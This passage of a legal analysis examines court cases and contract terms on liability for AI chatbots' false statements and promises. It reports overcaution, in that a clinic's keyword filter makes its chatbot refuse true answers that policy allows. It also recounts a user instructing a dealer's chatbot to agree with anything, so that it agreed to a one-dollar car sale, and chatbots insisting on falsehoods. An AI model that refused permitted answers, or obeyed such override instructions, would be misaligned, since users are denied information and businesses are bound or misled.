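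The judges cited no survey for any of this. Their last point is open to question, because a business may install a chatbot to save staff time even if customers only half believe it. But the Unfair Competition Act does not require proof that anyone was misled. The test is whether the answer was likely to mislead a reasonably informed and attentive consumer and to influence a decision. An enthusiastic "yes" followed by the offer of an appointment easily meets that test. The clinic's argument would be stronger in a misrepresentation case like *Moffatt*, where the claimant must have relied on the statement.

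Businesses now also have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, which the EU AI Act requires from 2 August 2026 (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). Such a notice might not have helped the clinic, because the court thought people trust an answer more when it comes from a computer.

### The price of the filter

The repair stopped the false answers, but it also stopped some true ones. Suppose the clinic still employs a dermatologist with the proper title, and a patient asks the chatbot whether a *Facharzt* for skin conditions works there. The correct answer is yes, which the clinic had been happy to advertise. But the chatbot is now instructed to answer neutrally, and if it writes the title anyway, the filter suppresses it. This is a *needless refusal*, in which the chatbot withholds an answer that the operator's policy allows.

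The filter also blocks the most useful answer about Rick and Nick, that neither of them is a *Facharzt*, because it blocks the word whether an answer claims the title or denies it. A filter for only the exact string "Facharzt" would have missed all three original false answers, which used the plural, *Fachärzte*, so the clinic's filter presumably covers other forms of the word as well. A synonym such as "expert surgeon" could still get past it.

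The court did not require the clinic to do any of this. The clinic had complained that two of the three prohibitions lacked an exception in case the directors ever completed the training. The judges replied that a claimant does not have to show an offender how to comply, and that the offender may choose how, for example by changing its advertising or having the doctors qualify. The clinic could also have given the chatbot a list of every doctor's qualifications to answer from. This would have preserved the true answers, but it is more work than a filter, and someone has to update the list when staff leave. The case gave the clinic no legal reason to do this extra work, because the association had sued over false statements and a neutral reply contains none.

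Lawyers advising businesses after the ruling recommend more than a single filter. Eckert's article suggests combining topic filters with spot checks, continuous monitoring and handing difficult questions to a person. Having staff answer questions about qualifications would have served the clinic's patients better than leaving those questions unanswered.

### What the order does

The association won an *injunction*, a court order to stop doing something, and its €260 with interest. The clinic must also pay the costs of the lawsuit. The association had not asked for damages, and no patient took part in the case. The court made no finding that anyone had booked a treatment because of the chatbot.

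The injunction prohibits the clinic from using the three titles for its directors, as its chatbot had done. For a breach, the court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 or order the detention of the managing directors, for up to six months at first and up to two years in total for repeated breaches. Both penalties apply only if the clinic is at fault, so it can argue against a fine if the chatbot calls Dr. Rick a specialist despite sensible safeguards, but not if it ignored the order.

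DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes this case and *Moffatt* as possible signs of a trend in which courts in effect hold companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell people. That is accurate for the injunction, but German courts could already order a business to correct a false statement on an ordinary web page without finding fault, and the Hamm judges extended that to text written by a chatbot. To claim damages under the Unfair Competition Act, however, a patient who booked because of the false title would have to show that the clinic had acted intentionally or negligently. The court's remarks about foreseeable questions and inexpensive precautions would help her more than its main argument.

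Eckert's article suggests that the principle behind the ruling may also apply in other fields, such as data protection and contract law. Eckert also expects Swiss courts to decide much the same way under Switzerland's unfair-competition statute. Little case law supports either prediction yet.

Some reports name the wrong defendant. According to DLA Piper's subtitle, the court held "doctors liable". OECD's *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, makes the same mistake. The association sued only the company. The directors appear in the order because they would be the ones detained if the company culpably broke the order. The confusion may come from an earlier case about before-and-after pictures in the clinic's advertising. In that case, the association sued both the company and its directors, according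 to BRANDI's *Vorher-Nachher-Bilder bei medizinischen Beauty-Eingriffen unzulässig* (2025), a press release from the law firm that represented the association.

### The appeal

The Federal Court of Justice may still review the judgment. It is the only court that can, because consumer associations have to bring this kind of case directly in a higher regional court. According to CMS, the Hamm court gave permission to appeal because the case depends on new legal questions about who is responsible for a chatbot's false information. Until the judgment is final, the association can enforce the three prohibitions only if it puts up security of €10,000 for each.

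CMS listed the judgment as not final in June 2026. DLA Piper wrote that month that the case "remains on appeal" but did not say whether the clinic had filed an appeal. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that an appeal had been filed, heard or decided. The clinic had one month from receiving the written judgment to appeal, so by now the ruling is either final or pending before the Federal Court of Justice.

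The picture case suggests how long an appeal might take. The Hamm court decided it on 29 August 2024 and the Federal Court of Justice on 31 July 2025 (German Medical Association [Bundesärztekammer], 2026). At that pace, the Federal Court of Justice would rule on the chatbot around April 2027.

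## The Hangzhou ruling: a chatbot's promise does not bind its company

The Hamm court treated a chatbot's false description of two doctors as the clinic's own conduct. Some months earlier, a court in eastern China held that a company owed nothing to a user after its chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400).

In June 2025, a user identified in published accounts only by the surname Liang had a younger sibling who was a candidate in that year's university entrance examination, according to Hangzhou Daily's *“如果生成内容有误,我将赔偿您10万元”* (2026). On 29 June, Liang asked a general-purpose chat app about a vocational college in Yunnan, and the app described a campus that does not exist. When Liang called it a liar, its replies repeated that the campus was real, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes.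 Its replies acknowledged the mistake only after Liang gave it the college's official admissions information.

Liang followed the suggestion and sued the app's developer in that court for 9,999 yuan, about a tenth of the promised sum. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026) reports that the court published the case on 29 December 2025, though much of the press coverage dates from January 2026. The court had not released the full judgment when the law firm King & Wood Mallesons analysed the case in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), so lawyers have had to work from the court's summary.

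The developer had trained the model and also ran the app, which made it both model provider and operator.

### Why the promise was not the company's

Under Chinese law, a contract requires *declarations of intention*, which are outward expressions of a will to create a legal effect. The court held that the app could not make such a declaration because only natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations can. The court still had to decide whether the promise was the company's declaration.

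Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a report in the courts' newspaper, list four reasons why the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. The app is not a person, so it could not act as the company's messenger, agent or representative. The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or communicating its own intentions. Under ordinary social ideas and trading habits, Liang had no reasonable ground to trust a randomly generated promise. Finally, there was no evidence that the company had told the public it would stand by whatever the app generated.

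The AI's lack of personhood is not enough to justify the result. A ticket machine is not a person either, and its owner still has to honour the tickets it sells. The difference is that the owner installed the machine to sell tickets, whereas this company offered an app that writes text and looks things up. Nobody would expect to negotiate compensation with the company through that app. Liang was not the first to receive such an offer. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes an AI that offered to sign a security guard's poetry to its company, also for 100,000 yuan. The AI proposed a signing date, but the deal never happened.

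### Why Liang had to prove fault

Liang also claimed that the false information about the campus was itself a wrong. Under Chinese law, the producer of a defective product is strictly liable for the harm it causes, while the provider of a service is normally liable only if at fault. The court classified the app as a service, relying on China's interim rules for generative AI.

It also explained why strict liability would be unsuitable. A chat app has no specific purpose, and there is no workable quality test for its answers. The information it generates is not usually highly dangerous. The company can't foresee or control the answers well enough. Strict liability might also overburden providers and hold back the AI industry.

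Most of this reasoning fits a general chat app much better than a shop's assistant. A refund assistant has a specific purpose, and a tester can easily check its answers against the 30-day rule. The argument about control is also weaker than it looks, because a company that can't predict what its software will tell people still chooses to release it. Protecting the industry is a policy choice to leave some losses with users so that the technology develops faster. Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade tribunal, defended that choice in a comment that Song and Wu's newspaper printed beside the report. Xiao warned that heavy liability at an early stage could have a "chilling effect", and argued that a fault rule lets judges adjust the standard of care as the technology changes.

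The court then set out what a careful provider has to do. It must screen strictly for illegal and harmful content. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, describes this as a duty of result: if such content appears, the provider is at fault. For ordinary inaccuracies the provider has only a duty to make reasonable efforts, and the following precautions satisfied the court:

- The company displayed notices that the content might be inaccurate on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and prominently in the chat interface.
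- It used *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds relevant documents and passes them to the model before it answers.
- It had several layers of safeguards, and its model had been through the security assessment and filing that the state requires.

The court did not expect the company to check every answer, because it thought this technically unrealistic for an app that takes questions on any subject. According to CTILS, the court would demand more in fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship, and would want a timely warning when a question concerns someone's safety or property.

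This standard's weak point is that it only requires a provider to be as reliable as the market average, so a provider can ignore a cheap improvement as long as its competitors do too. The published accounts also describe the techniques the company used but not how often the app gets facts about colleges wrong, which a user choosing a college would want to know.

Liang would have lost even if the company had been careless. Liang sought compensation for a missed chance to apply and for the cost of checking the facts and pursuing the complaint, all of it pure economic loss. But Liang gave no valid evidence of such a loss, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected any decision about applying. That finding makes sense, since Liang had spotted the error during the conversation.

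China's Supreme People's Court has since issued opinions instructing judges to require fault for harms involving AI unless a statute provides otherwise (*最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 7 September 2026). Judges should consider factors including how autonomous the system is, what precautions the developer took, and what precautions were technically possible. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that such opinions create no new law but have considerable practical authority.

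Providers can still be found at fault. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article on the thinking behind the opinions, mentions the Hangzhou case alongside one in which a court held the provider liable after its AI invented a criminal charge.

### When the assistant belongs to the shop

The Hangzhou court did not need to decide what happens when a shop's own assistant makes a promise to a customer. Li Peiran, a judge's assistant at the Beijing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court, argues in Beijing Daily's *电商智能客服的承诺算不算数？* (2026) that the promise can become part of the contract of sale if the shop deployed the assistant itself and the answer was clear and specific. "Full refund if the goods are damaged in transit" would qualify, but "we will try to sort this out" would not. A shop does not have to bear the full consequences of an obvious error that the customer knew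 about or should have known about.

An official of the China Consumers Association makes a similar distinction in *AI客服承诺不实怎么办* (Qi, 2026). The official treats the output of a business's own customer-service AI as part of the service the business provides, but says that an answer from a third party's general-purpose AI usually cannot represent the business's official promise.

Qi gives the example of a buyer named Gong, who chose a used car in a dealer's app in April 2026. The app's assistant told Gong that the 28,700 yuan price included the transfer and registration fees. Gong paid a 2,000 yuan deposit, and a salesperson then asked for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer.

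A national standard for combining human and AI customer service took effect on 1 September 2026. Wu Yansong, who helped draft it, argues in People's Daily's *被AI客服“答非所问”折磨？* (2026) that a business cannot refuse to keep a promise just because an algorithm generated it. The standard is only a recommendation, but Wu says in Legal Daily's *《顾客联络服务 人工与智能客户服务协同要求》实施 AI与人工客服流转规则有“标”可依* (2026) that courts could use it as evidence of normal industry practice. Together, these statements suggest that a Chinese shop would be unwise to rely on the Hangzhou case, though none of them is a court ruling.

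### A 10% refund and a one-dollar car

Other legal systems have several rules for unauthorised promises, and two offers show how they differ. In the first, a customer of the appliance shop finds a scratch on her new £80 kettle and is about to return it within the 30 days. The assistant offers her a 10% refund if she keeps it, and she agrees, but the shop has never approved partial refunds. In common-law countries a promise generally binds only if the other side gives something in exchange, which she does by agreeing not to return the kettle.

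In the second, a car dealer's assistant agrees to sell a new car for one dollar. Something like this happened in December 2023, when Chris Bakke told a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and then offered a dollar for a Chevrolet Tahoe.

**Apparent authority** depends on what the business led the customer to believe. The shop put the assistant on its site as customer service, and shops often offer a little money back on a scratched item, so the kettle customer can reasonably believe the shop allows the assistant to do the same. The shop would have to pay her £8 if the court accepts that the doctrine covers software. The car buyer's claim fails because nobody reasonably believes a dealer lets its chatbot give cars away.

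**Electronic-agent rules** address the objection that no one at the business agreed to anything. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, defines an *electronic agent* as a program that acts or responds without human review, and it allows such a program to form a contract with an individual. The official comment, written in 1999, leaves courts free to extend the definition to programs that might later act autonomously. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A 2005 United Nations convention on electronic communications has a similar rule for international contracts, but it excludes purchases for personal or household use.

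Under these rules, neither the kettle deal nor the car deal fails merely because a machine made it. The rules don't determine whether the promise counts as the shop's, which a US court would still have to decide under ordinary contract or agency law.

The UN's trade law commission went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which countries can choose to adopt. It attributes a system's actions to whoever uses the system for that purpose. But the other party cannot rely on an action if they knew, or should have known, that the system's user could not reasonably have expected it. Under this rule, the shop would owe the £8, because the customer had no way of knowing that partial refunds were against its policy. Bakke would not be able to hold the dealer to the sale, because he knew the dealer did not expect to sell a Tahoe for a dollar.

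The law of **mistake** leads to much the same results. A buyer generally cannot hold a seller to an offer that the buyer knows is a mistake. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), a website listed laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them, and Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to enforce the sales because the buyers knew the price was wrong. In the United States, the seller can usually cancel if the buyer had reason to know of the mistake. A price of one dollar for a car gives the buyer reason to know, unlike an offer of a 10% refund.

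This doctrine requires somebody to have been mistaken, but nobody at the shop had any belief about the kettle offer. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Because no human had made the trades, the court looked at what the programmer of the winning side's software had known at the time, and it upheld the trades. A shop's customer is human, so a court can ask what the customer knew. It could then regard the shop as mistaken about what its assistant was offering, although no court seems to have settled this point for a language model.

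The rules agree on these two offers because the offers are so far apart. A case reported in People's Daily falls between them. A man selling a second-hand sound card for 1,000 yuan accepted the platform's suggestion to let its AI handle the listing. When a buyer haggled, the AI cut the price to 400 yuan. The seller noticed only after the buyer had ordered, and closed the order. If the buyer had sued, the seller's argument that the price was an obvious error would have been weak, because bargains are common on second-hand sites. Since the seller had also put the AI in charge of selling, the buyer would have had a good claim to the sound card, leaving the seller to seek the missing 600 yuan from the platform.

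### The contract ChatGPT signed

A California lawsuit concerns a promise much closer to Liang's. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes the complaint in *Craddock v. OpenAI*, filed on 7 July 2026. The plaintiff, who runs a bridal design business and paid for a premium ChatGPT subscription, says ChatGPT wrote defective confidentiality agreements, which she sent to manufacturers. During an overnight conversation in July 2025, she asked it to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information secret. She alleges that it replied with an electronic signature and claimed this was binding under the E-SIGN Act. She argues that OpenAI has broken that contract.

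The Act helps her little because it defines an electronic signature as one that a person makes or adopts with the intent to sign, so she has to show that the signature was OpenAI's. She alleges that OpenAI "intentionally created the conditions" in which ChatGPT seemed to speak with authority in the first person. Pointing to the company's own conduct is the right kind of argument for apparent authority, but the belief that ChatGPT had that authority must also be reasonable. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a tool that drafts documents for its users, and few people would expect it to sign on the seller's behalf. The Hangzhou court's reasoning would defeat her claim too.

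Her other claims do not depend on a contract. She accuses OpenAI of negligent and intentional misrepresentation of what ChatGPT could do, and of breaking consumer protection laws in California and Colorado. When Daily Journal reported on the case on 9 July 2026, it was before a magistrate judge in San Francisco with no ruling, and OpenAI could not be reached for comment.

### Why Moffatt needed no contract

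Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt even though the tribunal did not find that its chatbot had made a contract. In a misrepresentation claim, it doesn't matter whether the company authorised the promise or meant to be bound by it. The customer recovers what they lost by believing the false statement.

This can be worth more than the promised refund. Suppose the scratched kettle is worth £65. If the assistant had correctly told the customer that the shop gives no partial refunds, she would have returned the kettle and had her £80 back. By the time she learns the truth, the 30 days are over, and she has lost £15 by keeping the kettle, more than the £8 she was promised. If the kettle is worth £75, she has lost only £5 and would do better with a contract claim. She would also not have to show in contract that the shop was careless, as she does here.

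The man who was offered a car for a dollar lost nothing and never believed the offer. Liang's case is nearly as weak, because the false campus had not affected any application and Liang did little in reliance on the promise except sue. Gong, the used-car buyer, has a much better case, because Gong paid the deposit after the assistant gave a wrong answer about the fees. Gong asked only for the 2,000 yuan back and did not try to enforce the quoted price. Qi does not report how that complaint ended.

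## Google's AI answers in Munich and Delaware: false statements and warning labels

Gong, the used-car buyer, chose to ask the dealer's assistant. An assistant can also give its users false information about other people. Those people have no contract with the company and did not rely on the answer, so they usually sue over damage to their reputation. Google is the defendant in the main cases. It trains its own models and runs the services built on them, so it has no vendor or model provider to blame.

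### A publisher mistaken for a scam

Verlagshaus24 is a German publisher's online shop. On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the shop's name and *Betrugsmasche* (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. Above the results, Google displayed an AI Overview, a short text that a language model writes from web pages. It began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices, listing subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent name changes. It also advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A search six days later produced a similar text.

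The overviews had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source they listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning did not mention the publisher.

The publisher's lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Google's overviews later changed, and one warned readers not to mistake the shop for the dubious company. In a judgment of 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I still granted the publisher and a subsidiary most of the interim injunction they had requested (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26).

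### Why the text was Google's own statement

Under German law, people and companies can demand that anyone unlawfully damaging their reputation stop, even if that party is not at fault. Search engines usually get more lenient treatment. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine must act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation, because it cannot check every page it lists, it has no contact with the pages' authors, and people could hardly use the internet without it.

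Google argued that this rule covered its overviews because they summarised other people's pages, and the links beside each passage made this clear to readers. It also said it could not tell from the complaints whether the publisher had ties to the other companies. To show that not everything in the overviews was made up, Google submitted reviews and forum posts in which the publisher's customers complained about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and changing names.

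The court rejected this argument because the overview answered the search query in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and added advice. The overview also contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, including the connection to the other companies. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court therefore treated the text as Google's own statement.

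The judges also thought the reasons for the lenient rule did not apply. Google could compare an overview with the pages it came from without contacting their authors, and people can find their way around the internet without overviews. Under the lenient rule, the publisher might have had nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the false claims.

That last reason is convincing for claims the AI invented. It is weaker for a faithful summary of a false review, because the publisher could pursue the reviewer. The court still held Google responsible for the claims that resembled customer reviews, because the overview had reworded them and anonymous reviews did not prove them true.

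Four days later, the Berlin Regional Court II ruled for Google in a dispute over overviews that compared branded perfumes with cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) notes that these texts largely stayed within the search results and that a link supported each statement. The Berlin case also raised the trademark question of whether Google had used the brands in its own commercial communication. Beckmann's *LG Berlin II* (2026) reports that the court found Google had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content.

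*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, prefers the Berlin approach and warns that the Munich one could encourage overly restrictive moderation. For example, Google could stop showing overviews for any search that contains the word "scam". This would protect innocent publishers, but readers would lose accurate warnings about real fraudsters. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

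The judges also considered a compromise, under which Google would have to check an overview only after a complaint, but would have to check every complaint, not just those about obvious violations. Google would still have lost, because it had not compared the text with its sources even after the publisher complained. Grünecker thinks this part of the judgment may matter more to search engines than whose statement it was. The compromise would also work for smaller companies, which cannot predict every false statement their assistants might make about strangers.

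The Munich court's reasoning is harder to apply to the appliance shop, which chose to offer an assistant but does not control the underlying model's algorithms. The Hamm court's decision against the clinic suggests that the shop would still be responsible for what its assistant tells people. Neither court had to decide whether the model provider would also be responsible.

### The order and the appeal

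The injunction bars Google from repeating eight allegations about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary, as they appeared in the overviews. A breach carries the same penalties as in the clinic's case. The order is not limited to Germany. The court granted it even though the overviews had changed, because Google had signed no undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the false text again.

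LG München I refused to ban two further statements. One was that the publisher worked with a certain debt collector, which the publisher had not shown to be false. The other was that the publisher sold subscriptions by dubious means and collected debts. The judges said this appeared in neither overview. That seems to be a mistake, because the last sentence of the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, describes a "known scam" in almost exactly those words.

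Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a higher court hearing or deciding an appeal. Appeals in interim proceedings end at the higher regional court, so the dispute could reach the Federal Court of Justice only through a full lawsuit.

Other German courts have granted interim injunctions over AI answers. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court prohibited xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, from repeating a false statement about the campaign organisation Campact that Grok's account on X had posted, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that Grok had claimed taxpayers' money financed Campact.

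*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a case about AI Mode, a part of Google's search that writes longer answers. AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor wrote to Google the day he learned of the error, but Google declined to act, and the Aachen Regional Court banned the answers.

### Starbuck's case in Delaware

In December 2023 Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, discovered that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He complained publicly and corresponded with a Google employee, who told him in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He wrote to Google again on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received the letters. In October he sued Google for defamation, seeking $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist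 sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

The complaint lists 22 false statements that Google's AI allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. The AI allegedly said, among other things, that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of this is true. All 22 statements date from long after Google merged Bard into Gemini, its current AI, although a Google spokesperson told the press that the case mostly concerned Bard errors that the company had addressed in 2023, and Claims Journal also presents it as a case about Bard. The Bard errors matter mainly as evidence that Google knew it had a problem.

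On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams allowed *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* to proceed. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the claimant could possibly win, so the decision establishes little about Google's liability.

Google objected that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the 22 statements. Starbuck pointed to two people who had asked him about things Google's AI had told them, and to an answer in which the AI said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck could not accuse the AI of constant falsehoods and then rely on its output. That is a strong objection, since a chatbot normally cannot see how many people received an answer. But Adams held that she could not rule out the figure before the parties had exchanged evidence.

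Because the parties treated Starbuck as a public figure, he must also prove *actual malice*, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He must show by clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind; carelessness by the company as a whole is not enough. Adams thought Starbuck's letters to the legal department might help prove this, but she did not know which false statements they mentioned because neither side had filed them.

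Starbuck still has to prove who received the statements and what the responsible people at Google knew. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that identifying the two people who approached him may be difficult. Google assumed, only for this motion, that an AI's answer can be defamatory, so it can still contest that later. The ruling does not discuss Section 230's protection for websites. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, the speakers explain why they think Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content.

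### What "AI can make mistakes" changes

In Munich, Google argued that users know they should not trust AI answers blindly and can check the links, much as the clinic in Hamm had argued that everybody knows AI makes mistakes. In Delaware, it argued that no reasonable person would rely on the answers because users were shown warnings.

The Munich court replied that authors remain responsible for a false statement even if readers could discover that it is false. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers: if a front-page headline makes a complete statement, the paper is liable for it even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The judges also observed that if users had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

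The court added that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and that further information was available only by clicking on a symbol beside it. The court therefore did not decide what effect a prominent warning inside the text would have had. Such a warning would have removed one of the court's reasons but probably not changed the outcome, since the headline rule would still apply and the injunction did not depend on whether Google had been careful.

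Suppose the appliance shop puts "AI can make mistakes" under its chat window. The assistant then tells a customer, falsely, that a rival's kettles have caught fire, and she cancels her order with the rival. The rival never saw or agreed to the warning, so the warning can affect the rival's claim only through its effect on the customer or as evidence of how the shop behaved.

In a defamation claim, the label could affect whether a reasonable reader would believe the statement. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 over a false answer ChatGPT gave a journalist about a radio host. Based on evidence that included the warnings users had seen, the court concluded that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. It also asked whether the journalist had actually believed it. Adams noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof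 that anyone believed a defamatory statement. She put off deciding the effect of Google's warnings because she had no evidence of what they said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them.

The label does little for the rival because it appears under every reply, so it gives the customer no special reason to doubt this one. Even if she only half believes the story, a cautious customer may well avoid a kettle that might catch fire. A notice that the assistant has no information about other brands would give her more reason to doubt the claim, though it would look odd next to a confident answer about one of them.

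A warning label may also be evidence of a company's state of mind. In *Walters*, the warnings helped OpenAI defend against the accusation of actual malice, and there was no evidence that anyone at the company knew the particular answer was probably false. Starbuck says he told Google about the falsehoods before the 22 statements appeared. If he can prove that the right people at Google knew, a general warning should do little to protect Google, because warning that some answers may be wrong does not excuse a company for continuing to publish one it knows is wrong.

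A label has more effect on a customer's own claim, because she must show **reasonable reliance** to prove misrepresentation. If the assistant tells her that she has 60 days to return a kettle, the shop can argue that it had warned her to check. But the shop provides the assistant to answer such questions, and in *Moffatt* the tribunal did not expect customers to check one part of a website against another. A label that said "The returns page decides how long you have", with a link, would give the shop a better argument. For unauthorised promises, the most useful label would state the assistant's limits. A customer who has read that only staff can approve partial refunds cannot easily claim that the assistant appeared to have that authority.

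Warnings can also be part of reasonable care, as in Hangzhou, where the court counted the app's notices among the precautions that cleared its developer. A company that knows of a danger may have a duty to warn people about it, and a label that conceals the nature of the danger is a poor warning. The customer with the cracked kettle would not learn from "AI can make mistakes" that the assistant cannot judge whether the kettle is safe to use. A better label would be "Do not use a cracked kettle, whatever the assistant says." That warning would protect her guest only if she followed it, but if she didn't, the shop could at least argue that it had warned the one person it could reach.

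## Contracts between model providers and operators, and the PocketOS data loss

A warning under a chat window has little effect on people who never agreed to it. Model providers give businesses much the same warning, but in a contract the business accepts when it opens an account. If an operator compensates its customers and then asks its provider to share the cost, that contract largely determines how much the operator recovers.

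### The standard terms

In these contracts, "customer" means the business that holds the account. In the appliance shop's case, that is the vendor, or the shop itself if it built its own assistant.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the account holder receives the model's outputs "as is", with no promise that they are accurate. Before using or sharing an output, the account holder must judge whether it is suitable for the intended purpose and whether a person should review it. The account holder must also tell its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. A shop with a live chat window cannot review each answer before the shopper reads it, so in practice it can only test the assistant beforehand and check a sample of its answers afterwards.

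A shop on these terms also promises Anthropic that it will warn shoppers not to trust the assistant's answers, but under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, it can be liable to shoppers for those answers.

OpenAI's only promise about quality in the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement is that the services will match their documentation "in all material respects". OpenAI does not promise accurate answers, and the account holder alone is responsible for evaluating them. The account holder has a claim if a documented function doesn't work, but probably has none under this promise if everything works as described and the model wrongly tells a shopper that she has 60 days to return a kettle.

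Vendors write similar terms. Anysphere makes Cursor, a tool that connects language models to a programmer's files and systems. Its *Terms of Service* make users responsible for evaluating Cursor's output and for all the risks of using it. Users who turn on the feature that runs generated code without asking first also take on the risk of outages and lost data.

Providers revise these contracts often. Anthropic's terms took effect on 17 June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms* in ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. ConductAtlas gives 13 January 2026 for Cursor's. OpenAI has replaced its May 2025 agreement with one dated 1 January 2026, and the copy in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* still excludes indirect losses.

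| | OpenAI, May 2025 version | Anthropic, from 17 June 2025 | Anysphere, from 13 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | Services match their documentation | None | None |
| Who checks outputs | Account holder | Account holder, who must also warn its users | User |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 6 months, or US$100 if that is more |
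| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits and goodwill |
| Indemnity for the account holder | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | None in the standard terms |
| Indemnity from the account holder | Claims over its applications, its content or its breaches | Claims over inputs, data it supplied or prohibited uses | Claims over misuse, breaches or infringing inputs |

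The caps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms protect the account holder as well as the provider. But neither cap applies to the indemnities, where an account holder can lose the most. Suppose the guest scalded by the cracked kettle sues OpenAI because its model produced the answer that the kettle was safe. Under the agreement, the vendor's assistant is a customer application, so the vendor has to pay OpenAI's legal fees and any damages, without a limit. The clause has no exception for carelessness by OpenAI.

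Anthropic's version is narrower because the account holder does not have to indemnify Anthropic to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the contract. However, the account holder's duty covers claims "related to" inputs, which include whatever customers type, so Anthropic could argue that the guest's claim relates to the question about the crack.

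The shop may never see any of these documents, because its contract is with the vendor. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software agreements that binds the software firm's clients to Anthropic's terms. Under the clause, the clients also acknowledge that they should not rely on factual statements in the outputs without checking them. A disclaimer that Anthropic wrote for software developers therefore applies to a shop that has never dealt with Anthropic.

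Under some terms, an operator can claim even less. OpenAI and Anysphere accept no liability for test versions of their services, so an operator should check whether a new feature is still officially a test. Shops that send OpenAI a feed of their products accept its *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which cap OpenAI's total liability at US$1,000. If ChatGPT advertised the £80 kettle at £8, that cap would cover the lost margin on about ten kettles, provided the loss counted as direct.

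Courts do not enforce every liability cap. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with businesses outside Europe, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) the state's Supreme Court refused to let a contract limit damages for wilful injury. OpenAI's agreement lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but a mistaken refund period is unlikely to count as either. A bill in the US Congress would void some caps between AI developers and the businesses that deploy their systems, but it is not law.

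Few rulings will clarify these clauses soon, because OpenAI and Anthropic both send disputes to arbitration, which is usually private. This may be one reason the public chatbot cases are mostly between companies and the people their chatbots misinformed or described falsely.

### Why the indemnities cover copyright and not wrong answers

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to defend account holders who are sued for infringing intellectual property by using the model or its outputs. When Anthropic made its promise near the end of 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM, Adobe and Shutterstock had already announced theirs, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises anything similar if the assistant gets a refund rule wrong.

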